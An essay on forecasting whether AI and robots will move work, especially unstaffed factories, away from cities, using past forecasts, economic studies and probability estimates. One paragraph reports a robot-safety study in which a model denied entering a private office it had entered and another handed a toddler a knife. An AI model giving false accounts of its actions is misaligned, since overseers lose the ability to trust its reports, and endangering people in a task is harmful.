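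Counting jobs at home can also miss work that goes abroad. Suppose American firms employ 100,000 accountants in the United States, demand doubles over ten years, and the firms hire 10,000 more there and 90,000 in India. The occupation has grown by 10 per cent at home, although 90 per cent of the new jobs went abroad. Ozimek's job counts also don't test the Economic Policy Institute's argument that the option of hiring abroad could hold down wages even if nobody used it.

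The forecast period isn't over either, because Blinder's second decade ends in 2027. The pandemic showed that whole teams could work without an office, and the economist Anna Stansbury told Fortune (2022) that companies had not yet sent many graduate jobs abroad but could save a great deal by doing so. Fortune (2023) reported that the head of an association of personnel managers had an employee who asked to move from Virginia to North Carolina and work remotely. He moved the job to India instead, at 40 per cent lower labour cost. One case is weak evidence, but it is the kind of decision Blinder had in mind.

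According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), sectors such as banking, software, consulting and law added an average of 569,000 American jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, then lost 191,000 a year over the latest three years. Overhiring during the pandemic explains part of this, and AI and offshoring may explain some of the rest. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that the most threatened jobs are a small share of the total. If Ozimek repeated the test today, the most offshorable jobs could well look worse. But a fall in their numbers wouldn't show that the work had gone to India, because AI may now do some of it.

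### The falling cost of distance

In *Spatial Economics*, the consulting firm Bain & Company (2016) forecast that the cost of moving people, goods and information would fall sharply over the next two decades. Small automated factories, shops and restaurants would then become profitable in thinly populated places, and people would move there. This forecast is similar to the robot scenarios. It runs until 2036, so about half of the forecast period has passed.

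Bain warned readers not to treat its projections as "definitive forecasts", but many of them have dates, so they can be checked. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts on forecasting AI what researchers should work on, and checking forecasts before they are fully due was among the experts' highest priorities. New technologies often spread slowly at first, so it would be unfair to call a twenty-year forecast wrong because less than half of the change has happened after ten years, but it is fair to score the parts that are due.

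| Bain's claim | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit bring fast internet to sparsely populated areas | From about 2020 | Broadly right |
| A household robot for about $30,000 | Mid-2020s | Right on price, less so on ability |
| Delivery by drone within an hour for about $1 | 2020 | Missed |
| Casual restaurants able to run with 7 or 8 staff instead of 25 | 2025 | Missed |
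| 10 to 25 million fewer people within ten miles of a city hall, compared with cities keeping their 2010 share | 2025 | Some movement outward, probably less |
| Driverless cars widespread | Late 2020s | Still open |

The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, but planned to have a remote worker guide the robot through chores it couldn't do alone. As in the studies by Albright and by Kott and Perconti, the forecast about information was the most accurate, and physical work in ordinary places lagged.

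Bain also expected central cities as a group to lose more than half a million people a year. Large urban counties did lose people in 2021, but by 2024 many were growing again. Bain thought traditional suburbs would be squeezed between lively city centres and "New Villages" more than 50 miles out, but during the pandemic, people leaving big-city centres went mainly to the suburbs. So Bain, like the early forecasters of telecommuting, was partly right that people would move outward but wrong about how far.

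### The record link by link

The table applies the four links to the forecasts in the previous four sections. "Yes" means most of what the forecasters expected happened, even if late. "Partly" means it happened in some places, for some products or for a few years.

| Forecast | Capability | Adoption | Relocation | Local benefit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommuting, 1970s to 1990s | Yes | Yes | Partly, to suburbs | Unclear | About 30 years |
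| Automatic factories, 1950s | Partly | Partly | No | No | Most had no date |
| Lights-out factories, 1970s and 1980s | Partly | No | No | No | 26 years so far |
| Robot factories near customers, 2010s | Partly | No | No, closed or never opened | No | Abandoned by 2024 |
| Telecottages, 1980s and 1990s | Yes | No | No | No | Never happened |
| Call centres in small towns, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, for some years | Little |
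| Rural data centres, from 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for new sites | Partly, mostly tax | About 20 years |
| Unattended night shifts, 1980s | Partly | Partly | Partly, added to day work | Not claimed | None |

The last row is about hours, so it doesn't belong in a count of work moving to new places. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit, and the same method works here, with half a point for each "partly" and nothing for "unclear".

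| Seven forecasts about place | Capability | Adoption | Relocation | Local benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully true | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| With half points | 79% | 50% | 29% | 14% |

These forecasters were about as accurate on the technology's capabilities as the military forecasters, who averaged 0.76. They did much worse on what firms would do with the technology, and worst on who would gain.

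Four of the seven forecasts failed before firms had widely adopted the technology, so only the other three can be used to check whether work relocated as predicted. Of those three, data centres moved to the countryside, and the other two kinds of work moved part of the way. On this evidence, a forecaster who is sure that firms will adopt unstaffed factories should expect some relocation, but should not assume that the factories will move as far as the desert.

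### Why the count could mislead

One full success in seven is a rate of 14 per cent, but with so few cases, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent. Laplace's correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That gives 2 in 9, or 22 per cent, for relocation and 1 in 9, or 11 per cent, for local benefit. It also avoids treating something as impossible because it hasn't happened in seven tries.

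AI could help find more cases. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model an article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that people had found in it, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as people had. Reading thousands of old reports this way would take little work, but it would only help if they contained forecasts about where work would go.

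The list above may also leave out successes, because people retell forecasts that turned out to be absurd, such as Drucker's prediction that office commuting would end. Anyone who said in the 1950s that warehouses would move out to motorway junctions was right, but hardly anyone remembers those forecasts. If the list is missing three successes like these, the success rate for relocation forecasts rises from 1 in 7 to 4 in 10.

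Jayakumar (2019) complained in *The White-Collar Job Apocalypse That Didn't Happen* that the New York Times had presented Blinder's hypothesis and left out the arguments over offshoring at the time. One critic writing for the Cato Institute had pointed out that the United States lost 68,000 programming jobs between 2002 and 2005 but gained more than 210,000 in four other computer occupations that Blinder considered offshorable. A list of failed forecasts would include Blinder's but probably omit this reply, which held up better.

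One way to avoid a biased sample is to choose the forecasters before looking at how they did. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes asking the consultancy Arb Research to score Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their fiction and not for being right. Asimov and Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent. The software engineer Dan Luu took well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and the three with enough clear predictions to score got 3, 7 and 10 per cent right.

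Part of that gap comes from the grading. An article had credited one of the three, Ray Kurzweil, with 86 per cent accuracy on a list of his predictions, but Luu checked the same list and got 7 per cent. A grader who knows the outcome can read a vague prediction kindly or harshly. In the table above, for example, a stricter grader could score telecommuting "no" on relocation, because forecasters had promised a revival of the countryside rather than longer commutes. That would lower the average for relocation from 29 to 21 per cent.

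The cases also aren't independent. The three factory forecasts failed largely because robots were poor at assembly and couldn't cope with variation. If they count as one case, the list shrinks to five, and the rate for relocation rises to 1 in 5, or 40 per cent with half points. The forecasts about telecommuting, telecottages and call centres also all depended on employers trusting people they couldn't see.

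Splitting the list by what the work produces changes the result again. With half points, relocation scored 50 per cent for the four forecasts about handling information and zero for the three about making goods. Fang and colleagues' desert factory scenario belongs in the goods group. But even if one in three such forecasts came true, three independent ones would all fail about 30 per cent of the time, and these three were hardly independent.

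A forecaster could therefore defend a starting probability anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent for the relocation of factories, and a lower one for lasting gains to a remote town. These probabilities are for the change happening at any time. A forecast with a date, such as 2034 for phone assembly, should have a lower probability, because the changes in the table that did happen often took two or three decades.

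## Deciding how far AI changes the pattern

A starting probability of 10 to 30 per cent comes from treating AI as one more technology that was supposed to free work from cities. A higher probability requires a reason to think AI will succeed where earlier technologies mostly didn't. Some of the old forecasts failed because the machines weren't good enough, but telephones, email and the internet all worked, and most office work still stayed in and around cities. Economists had an explanation for this by the late 1990s.

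### Cheap calls and more meetings

In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (1998), Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser argued that better communication has two opposite effects on meetings. Cheap calls replace some meetings, but they also make it easier to start and maintain relationships, many of which lead to meetings.

Suppose an engineer has 10 business contacts and meets each of them in person once a month. Video calls then replace 40 per cent of these meetings, which leaves six a month. But the engineer can now keep up with 20 contacts, which makes 12 meetings a month at the new rate. In this example, in-person meetings increase whenever the number of contacts grows by more than two-thirds.

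Gaspar and Glaeser treated a city as a way to cut the cost of travelling to meetings. If communication leads to more meetings, it makes cities more valuable. They pointed out that people tend to phone others who live nearby, and that business travel had grown along with telecommunications. They cautiously concluded that telecommunications might strengthen cities, or at least was not a strong substitute for them. Most remote workers after 2020 still lived within reach of an office, which fits this view better than Drucker's.

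### Which counties gained from the internet

In *How Did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?* (2005), Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein studied records of how American businesses used the internet. They found that by the end of 2000, almost nine in ten workplaces with more than 100 employees used it for basic purposes such as email, in remote places as well as cities. Only about one in eight used it in more advanced ways, such as connecting their systems to those of suppliers, and those workplaces were more often in big cities.

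Their later paper, *The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), studied wages from 1995 to 2000. Advanced business use of the internet went along with faster wage growth, but mainly in counties that were already well off, with large, educated populations and many computer-intensive firms. It accounted for more than half of the gap in wage growth between those counties and the rest. A local boom may instead have led businesses to buy more technology, though the economists tried to rule that out.

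A technology can reach almost everywhere while most of the gains go to places that already have the skills to use it. A remote town with excellent AI but no engineers could gain as little as a remote town with email did in 2000.

### Why AI might be an exception

Both findings depend on people. The engineer's new contacts lead to meetings because people like to meet before they trust each other, and the rich counties gained because skilled workers lived there. Earlier tools connected workers who still had to live somewhere. If AI runs a business at both ends of the line, two agents can agree on a delivery without either of them needing lunch, a school or a house. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own.)

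Two of Marshall's three reasons for cities would also weaken. A firm that needs another worker could start another copy of its agent, so it wouldn't need a local pool of workers. It could also send a skill that one plant's robots had learned to every other plant the same evening, so knowledge of the trade would no longer be concentrated in a particular town. The third reason, links with suppliers, would remain.

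Progress toward such agents has been fast. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, so most projects still fell short.

Companies are also adopting AI quickly. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five, while electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farms. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents staff used interactively were working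 six hours for every hour an employee worked. If other firms follow, office work could change sooner than the two or three decades it took in the older cases.

The evidence that AI could change physical work is newer. In August 2025 some Anthropic employees with no background in robotics tried to get a robot dog to do a series of tasks. Claude couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that, less than a year later, a newer Claude model did everything the people had managed, without help and about 20 times faster than the quickest team. They add that this is far from solving robotics. Still, connecting and programming robots takes skilled people, whose wages are one reason small factories don't buy robots.

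### What robots can do, and what they cost

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain looked at robots that see, decide and act without human control. They left out ordinary industrial robots that repeat a fixed routine.

| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use | Over 99% reliable |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a person |
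| Connecting cables inside a computer | Severe limits in the laboratory | No robot had tried the whole task |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Robot positions planks, a person does the screwing |

The review also mentions a promising case at the Chinese battery maker CATL, which uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs and claims human speed and 99 per cent reliability. That reliability would be too low for phone assembly. At Fang and colleagues' threshold, machines do about 69 of the 75 steps, and if each step worked 99 per cent of the time, only half of the phones would get through those steps without an error. If each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time, 93 per cent would.

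Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning a robot's ability to use a skill on new objects or in a new place. Few demonstrations had shown it. A firm might therefore struggle to copy skills from plant to plant, since a robot trained in Shenzhen might fail in a differently arranged building in Chile. The firm could avoid the problem by making the second plant identical to the first, but homes and building sites would be harder to standardize.

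Part of that review may already be out of date. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from this year in which OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects. If that holds up, progress in general-purpose models will carry over to robots, which may then improve faster than they have in the past.

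Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ran their own tests, in which Claude models controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in written versions of six everyday situations. When they steered the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. These denials matter more for an empty factory than the other failures, because supervisors a thousand kilometres away would depend partly on the machine's account of what it had done, and would need cameras and sensors to check it. The tests were meant to provoke failures, so real rates should be lower.

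The price of robots is a bigger obstacle than what they can do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but that they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. If it grew at a steady rate over that time, it would be about 0.6 per cent in 2034, the year by which Fang and colleagues expect phone assembly to have moved. If prices fell four times as fast, the share would reach 10 per cent in 2036.

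These estimates compare robots with American workers. A phone company choosing a site can also hire people in countries with much lower wages, so its robots would have to be cheaper than those workers too. But a factory designed around robots could be much cheaper to run than one that puts robots into jobs designed for people. So the 0.3 per cent is a poor forecast for any single new plant, but it is a good reason to doubt that a large share of existing work will change soon.

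People have expected robots too soon before. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

### What still needs a place

Suppose the robots do become good and cheap. Some things around them will still be in particular places, and they don't all matter equally.

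Where owners live matters least, because shareholders in London can own a plant in Chile. Customers' location matters more, because most of them live in cities and will go on living there even if they stop working there, so there is a reason to make anything heavy or urgently needed nearby.

Suppliers may be the hardest thing for a manufacturer to leave behind. A phone has parts from many companies, and a maker that moves alone has to ship them all to the new site. If every supplier also ran unstaffed plants, they could all move together, but one company would have to go first. AI agents could make it easier to agree on a joint move, but the first company to move would still risk the others staying put.

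Robots still need people to assist and repair them. Amazon's Vulcan robot handles a huge variety of goods, but Rivière and Denain note that it calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which empties containers, needs an employee to bring it to the right spot. Remote operators can solve some of these problems. But replacing a broken part requires either a technician or a robot that can repair other robots, and the assembly tasks in the table suggest that such a robot is some way off.

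Law also affects where work is done. A factory needs a building permit, someone has to be responsible for accidents, and customs officers charge tariffs according to where a product was made. Governments can also require human supervision, as Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles does, though it lets the supervisor work remotely. So law may affect which country a plant is in more than how far it is from a town.

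Existing factories would slow a shift to remote places, even if the move were popular. If firms replace 3 per cent of their factory space each year, about 26 per cent will be new after ten years. If one new factory in five went to a remote place, far more than today, remote places would still have only about 5 per cent of all factory space. Data centres moved faster because the industry was growing so quickly that new sites soon outnumbered old ones. The number of phone and car factories isn't growing that quickly.

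Where work is done also depends on where the people who direct the agents live. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Sales staff also closed more deals each, and the company processed more contracts. This looks like Gaspar and Glaeser's second effect, with cheap agents creating more business for people to look after. Anthropic's staff could presumably do much of this work from anywhere, but the company has its headquarters in San Francisco, one of the most expensive cities in America.

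Some of these ties would loosen if AI could run whole companies alone, as Lee and colleagues assume. Nobody would need to read the agents' output, and machines might do the repairs. But customers and most of the old buildings would stay where they are, and tariffs would still apply.

### Where people use AI

Anthropic's Economic Index is the most detailed public record of where people use AI. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1 per cent of that population and 3 per cent of the use scores 3. In the September 2025 edition, Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India.

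Within the United States, Washington, D.C., ranked first with 3.82 and Utah second with 3.78, both ahead of California. D.C.'s score may be too high because many people who work there live in Maryland or Virginia and don't count as residents.

The January 2026 edition again broke use down by country and state, with data from November 2025. Use was still very uneven between countries but was evening out between American states (Anthropic, 2026). This is good evidence that AI spreads quickly within a rich country. It is weaker evidence about remote places, because a state can catch up entirely through office workers in its largest city. The index also covers only one company's product, which isn't available in China.

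The June 2026 edition looked at when people use Claude rather than where. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends, and that requests for help with business letters peaked between 10 and 11 in the morning. The work tasks people brought to Claude at night or at weekends were more often those of well-paid jobs. So people still decide when most of this AI works. But a task started at 5 p.m. may run through the night, and the mix of conversations doesn't show how long the AI ran.

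The June edition also includes a survey of about 9,700 users, who aren't typical of all workers. People in poorer countries thought AI could do a larger share of their work than people in rich countries did, by about 10 percentage points. If the difference is real, AI could reverse some earlier moves of work to poorer countries. Call-centre work that moved from New Brunswick to the Philippines might move again to a data centre in Ohio, but few of the jobs would move with it.

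### Exposure and jobs

Exposure is the share of a job's or region's tasks that AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Maps of exposure are popular because researchers can draw them before AI has had any effect.

In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) matched the skills of 151 million American workers with more than 13,000 AI tools. The tools could do work worth 11.7 per cent of all wages, about $1.2 trillion. Computing and technology jobs, where adoption was already visible, accounted for only 2.2 percentage points of this. The rest was mostly office work, spread across all states, not just the coastal technology hubs. Chopra and colleagues compare the index to a map of earthquake zones and write that it does not predict job losses or how soon firms will adopt AI. It also leaves out robots.

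Exposure to AI can be spread evenly across states and still be concentrated in cities within each state, because every state has a city with offices. The OECD estimates that 32 per cent of urban workers and 21 per cent of rural workers have jobs exposed to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied neighbourhoods using almost 5 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024. They had five language models rate each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do. Exposed jobs stayed concentrated in the core districts, including the technology area of Zhongguancun and the financial district, and the clusters there grew stronger. After 2022 exposed jobs also spread to a planned second centre on the city's eastern side, but hardly at all to the outer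 suburban counties.

Advertised pay moved in the opposite direction. He and colleagues compared neighbourhoods by their exposure in 2018, well before the release of ChatGPT. After the release, advertised wages in neighbourhoods with exposure one standard deviation higher fell by about 14 per cent relative to others. The fall was about 17.5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, but the 2024 figure could be due to chance. When they shuffled the exposure scores at random 500 times, only two shuffles gave a more extreme result. A second method also showed a fall, but it failed one of its checks because the neighbourhoods were already following different trends before 2022.

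Firms in Beijing seem to offer less for work that AI can do, but still advertise it in the city centre. This fits the older pattern, in which a technology changes what city work pays before it changes where the work is. However, the study looks at job adverts, which don't show whether anyone was hired or where the work was done.

Kikuchi (2025), in *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics*, reaches a similar conclusion for Tokyo, estimating that AI raised the concentration of activity by 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points. I would give this estimate little weight in any forecast because he built his measure of AI adoption partly from patents and investment, which are concentrated in central Tokyo anyway.

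*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026) needs even more care. It describes its 120 regions as an "illustrative calibration" and names no country, so its numbers only show how such a study could work. It reports that automation reduces employment most in rural regions, while AI raises wages, mainly in cities. It also cites an International Monetary Fund paper by Huang (2024), which used real American data from 2010 to 2021, mostly from before chatbots, and found that employment fell more in areas more exposed to AI.

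### Savannah and San Jose

Some researchers also use exposure to forecast which cities will grow. In *Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?* (2024), Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy start from the fact that language models can do much of the work of well-paid graduates, who are concentrated in expensive cities such as San Jose, California. If employers need fewer of these graduates, those cities could lose ground to smaller, cheaper ones such as Savannah, Georgia.

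For the forecast to hold, demand for exposed graduates has to fall, and then people and firms have to shift toward cheaper places. Data since 2024 give some support to the first step. American office industries have been losing jobs, and Chopra and colleagues cite payroll records in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to others. But Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no measurable effect on employment. They did find that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023, with the greatest loss among the lowest paid. They found no significant effect among top earners, on whom San Jose depends.

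The evidence from Beijing comes closest to testing the second step, and it gives that step little support. Wages fell in the exposed districts, but educated workers kept arriving. The fall in wages may help explain why the jobs stayed, because firms have less reason to leave an expensive city when its pay and rents drop.

Savannah would be a poor test. Hyundai began making cars at a large new plant outside the city in 2024 and plans to employ about 8,500 people there. The region may well grow quickly in the next few years, but a car factory beside a major port could explain that growth without language models. A fairer test would rank all American metropolitan areas by their AI exposure in 2022, then compare their growth in jobs and wages with their earlier trends. Those trends are a demanding benchmark, because the American government's own forecasts of growth by occupation have added little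 to extending past trends, according to a labour-market paper from Anthropic.

The table sorts the evidence by what it measures.

| Source | What it measures | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues, and later editions of the index | Use of Claude by country, state and hour | Adoption by people |
| Chopra and colleagues | Tasks AI could do, by state | Capability |
| He and colleagues | Job adverts and advertised pay in Beijing | Where firms want office workers |
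| Edlich and Slok | Wages and jobs by occupation | Effects on workers, but not on places |
| Tran and colleagues | An illustrative panel of regions | Nothing about a real region |
| Pew and JLL counts of data centres | Sites and capacity | Where computing happens |

Only the last row is about production, and data centres deliver their output by cable. None of this evidence measures where unstaffed plants make goods, because there are still too few to count.

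### How far to move from the base rate

Forecasters who think AI is different can estimate how different by asking why each earlier forecast failed. They should raise the base rate of successful forecasts only to account for failures whose cause AI removes.

On adoption, the seven earlier forecasts about place scored 3.5 out of 7, or 50 per cent, with half points for partial successes. The three factory forecasts account for 2.5 of the missing 3.5 points, largely because the machines couldn't do the work at an acceptable cost. Telecottages account for the other point, because employers didn't want to hire people they couldn't see, and better robots wouldn't have changed that. If today's AI would have recovered half of the points lost on factories, the score rises to 4.75, or 68 per cent. If it would have recovered only a quarter, the score is 59 per cent. I find the lower figure easier to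 defend at current robot prices. Both figures are for adoption at any time, not by 2034.

The same question gives a different answer for each link:

| Link | What AI changes | What would justify a large move |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Speeds it up a great deal for office work, and increasingly for robots | A plant that assembles several products runs for 30 days with nobody entering, and a copy of it elsewhere does the same |
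| Adoption | Speeds it up where software is enough; robots still wait on price | The share of tasks where robots are cheaper than people rises from 0.3% to several per cent within about three years |
| Relocation | Removes the need for staff nearby, but not for suppliers, customers or power | Firms in several industries choose remote sites without large subsidies or local ore to draw them |
| Local benefit | Probably lowers it, since fewer people work at the site | Incomes rise faster than in similar towns that nearly got a plant |

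Relocation is the hardest step to judge. Telecommuters stopped at the suburbs because they still had to go to the office, and call centres stayed near large towns because they needed enough workers. A plant that needs no workers would face neither limit, which is a good reason to raise the estimated probability of relocation. But telecommuters and call centres had no freight to move, and no forecast about factories has come true far enough to show what an owner would do with a plant that needs no workers. Until some owners have that choice, a forecaster should raise the probability only a little.

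Each piece of news should also count only once. If a robot learns to fit cables, that raises the probability that the technology is capable enough, which in turn raises the probability of the whole scenario. Raising the probability of relocation as well, because the news was exciting, would count the same news twice.

Only a robot that can repair other robots, cheaply and in places its makers have never seen, would justify revising the estimates for several links at once. It would remove the technicians from the plant and make remote sites more practical. It would also eliminate the last jobs a remote town could expect from the plant, so news of such a robot should raise the estimates for the first three links and lower the estimate for the fourth.

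## Putting a probability on the scenario and keeping it up to date

Estimates for separate links are most useful once someone combines them into a probability for a single claim. The claim here is about the United States, because its statistics are detailed enough to check the answer:

*By the end of 2036, at least 5 per cent of US manufacturing output will come from plants outside metropolitan areas that have no workers on site in normal running.*

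### What would have to happen

The claim is clear about what moves, where, how much and by when, but less clear about how large 5 per cent is and who would measure it.

Output here means value added, a plant's sales minus what it pays for materials and services. The *Gross Domestic Product* table for manufacturing in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. *Facts About Manufacturing*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, gives an annual rate of $3.2 trillion for the second quarter of 2026. Five per cent is therefore about $150 billion a year. If each unstaffed plant added $100 million, it would take 1,500 of them to make the claim true. The US Department of Agriculture's *Rural economies depend on different industries* counts 1,958 rural counties, so that is about three plants for every four counties. If the first opened in 2032, companies would have to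 open 300 a year, or more than one every working day.

A second FRED table gives manufacturing output inside metropolitan areas. Subtracting it from the national total shows that 14.3 per cent of manufacturing output came from outside them in 2001 and 13.9 per cent in 2023, and the share stayed between 13 and 15 per cent in between. The tables have different revision dates, so the shares could be slightly off. Five per cent of national manufacturing output is more than a third of what these places made in 2023.

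"Outside metropolitan areas" is a strict condition, because a metropolitan area includes whole counties from which many people commute to a city. Hsu (2026), in *Made in America*, reports on a GE Appliances plant in LaFayette, Georgia, where AI cameras look for errors on the assembly lines. LaFayette is a small town, but its county belongs to the Chattanooga metropolitan area, so an unstaffed plant there wouldn't count. An unstaffed plant in Denver wouldn't count either, so the future that Fang and colleagues describe could partly come true even if this claim fails.

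Checking whether the scenario came true has become harder. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has stopped publishing totals for metropolitan areas, partly because publishing them meant withholding more county figures to protect companies' privacy. Anyone checking now has to add up the county figures, and should fix the list of metropolitan counties in advance because the official list changes. They would also need a survey of plants, since BEA doesn't record whether a plant has workers on site. The county figures for 2024 came out in February 2026, which suggests that the 2036 result won't be known before late 2037.

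### Multiplying the links

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier links have held. Capability means that unstaffed plants can make a wide range of goods early enough for firms to build such plants. Adoption means that unstaffed plants anywhere in the country make at least 5 per cent of US output in 2036. Relocation means that new plants outside metropolitan areas make at least 5 per cent of output by themselves.

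| | First guess | Optimistic guess | Based on past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Adoption, given capability | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Relocation, given both | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| **Probability of the claim** | **4.8%** | **13.7%** | **4.0%** |
| Local jobs also rise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability with local jobs | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

The first two columns contain illustrative values, and the third uses the record of the seven earlier forecasts about place. Those forecasts scored 79 per cent on capability. If AI had recovered half of the missing points, the score would have been 89 per cent. The deadline lowers this to about 80 per cent, because plants that become possible in 2035 would miss it.

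The probability of adoption should be based only on cases where the technology worked. The seven forecasts scored 50 per cent on adoption, or 59 per cent after a modest adjustment for AI, but those scores include factories that failed because the machines weren't good enough. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.8 would therefore count the same failures twice. Firms adopted the technology in three of the four cases where it worked: telecommuting, call centres and rural data centres, but not telecottages. Only call centres arrived without a long delay, so the probability of adoption without one is one in four, or 0.25.

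Current evidence doesn't suggest a higher figure. Robots still compete with people on cost for only a tiny share of tasks, and firms mostly use AI to improve staffed factories. According to the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026), manufacturers initially used AI to predict breakdowns and check quality, and much of its present effect still comes from conventional AI models.

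For relocation, past cases supported a probability of 10 to 30 per cent with no deadline. A deadline lowers that and the absence of staff raises it, so 20 per cent is a reasonable compromise, though it may be too high. If unstaffed plants made 10 per cent of US output, half of that would have to come from outside metropolitan areas, compared with 14 per cent for factories today. Recent trends don't support a higher probability either. Conor Gowder of SSTI, a nonprofit that studies regional economies, found that metropolitan areas' share of private output rose from just under 90 per cent in 2001 to 91 per cent in 2023. The Economic Innovation Group found that after the pandemic rural counties lost manufacturing jobs while small urban ones gained them.

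The last link in the scenario is about jobs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an estimate that each extra robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs but didn't reduce total local employment, because service jobs grew. That estimate comes from factories that still had workers, who could spend their wages nearby. An unstaffed plant would pay few wages, so a probability of 0.2 seems more accurate than 0.3.

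### A good story feels more likely than it is

People who read a well-written scenario would probably guess that its probability is higher than 4 per cent. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed why in experiments.

The best-known example is about Linda, a fictional woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true.

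Linda's description fits the word "feminist", so adding the word makes the story more convincing but the claim less probable. Adding a cause to an event has the same effect. In April 1982 one group of students estimated the chance of a flood in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for a flood from any cause and 3.1 per cent for one caused by an earthquake.

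Professional forecasters did no better in a similar test at a congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. Others judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

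Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Noticing it helps, but often not enough. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose which statement about Linda to bet on, 56 per cent still made the mistake. On a rating version of the question, 36 per cent of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports rates of 80 per cent or more for some events and very low rates for others.

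Many details in the robot scenarios could have this effect. Dry air that keeps cameras clear and sunshine that powers the machines make it easier to imagine why a firm might move to a desert. But unstaffed plants are less likely to leave the cities *because of the climate* than to leave for any reason. One defence is to estimate the probability that the plants will leave at all before reading the explanation.

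### Splitting a claim can make it look too unlikely

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, which made the chance of winning the nomination about 2 per cent. When Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

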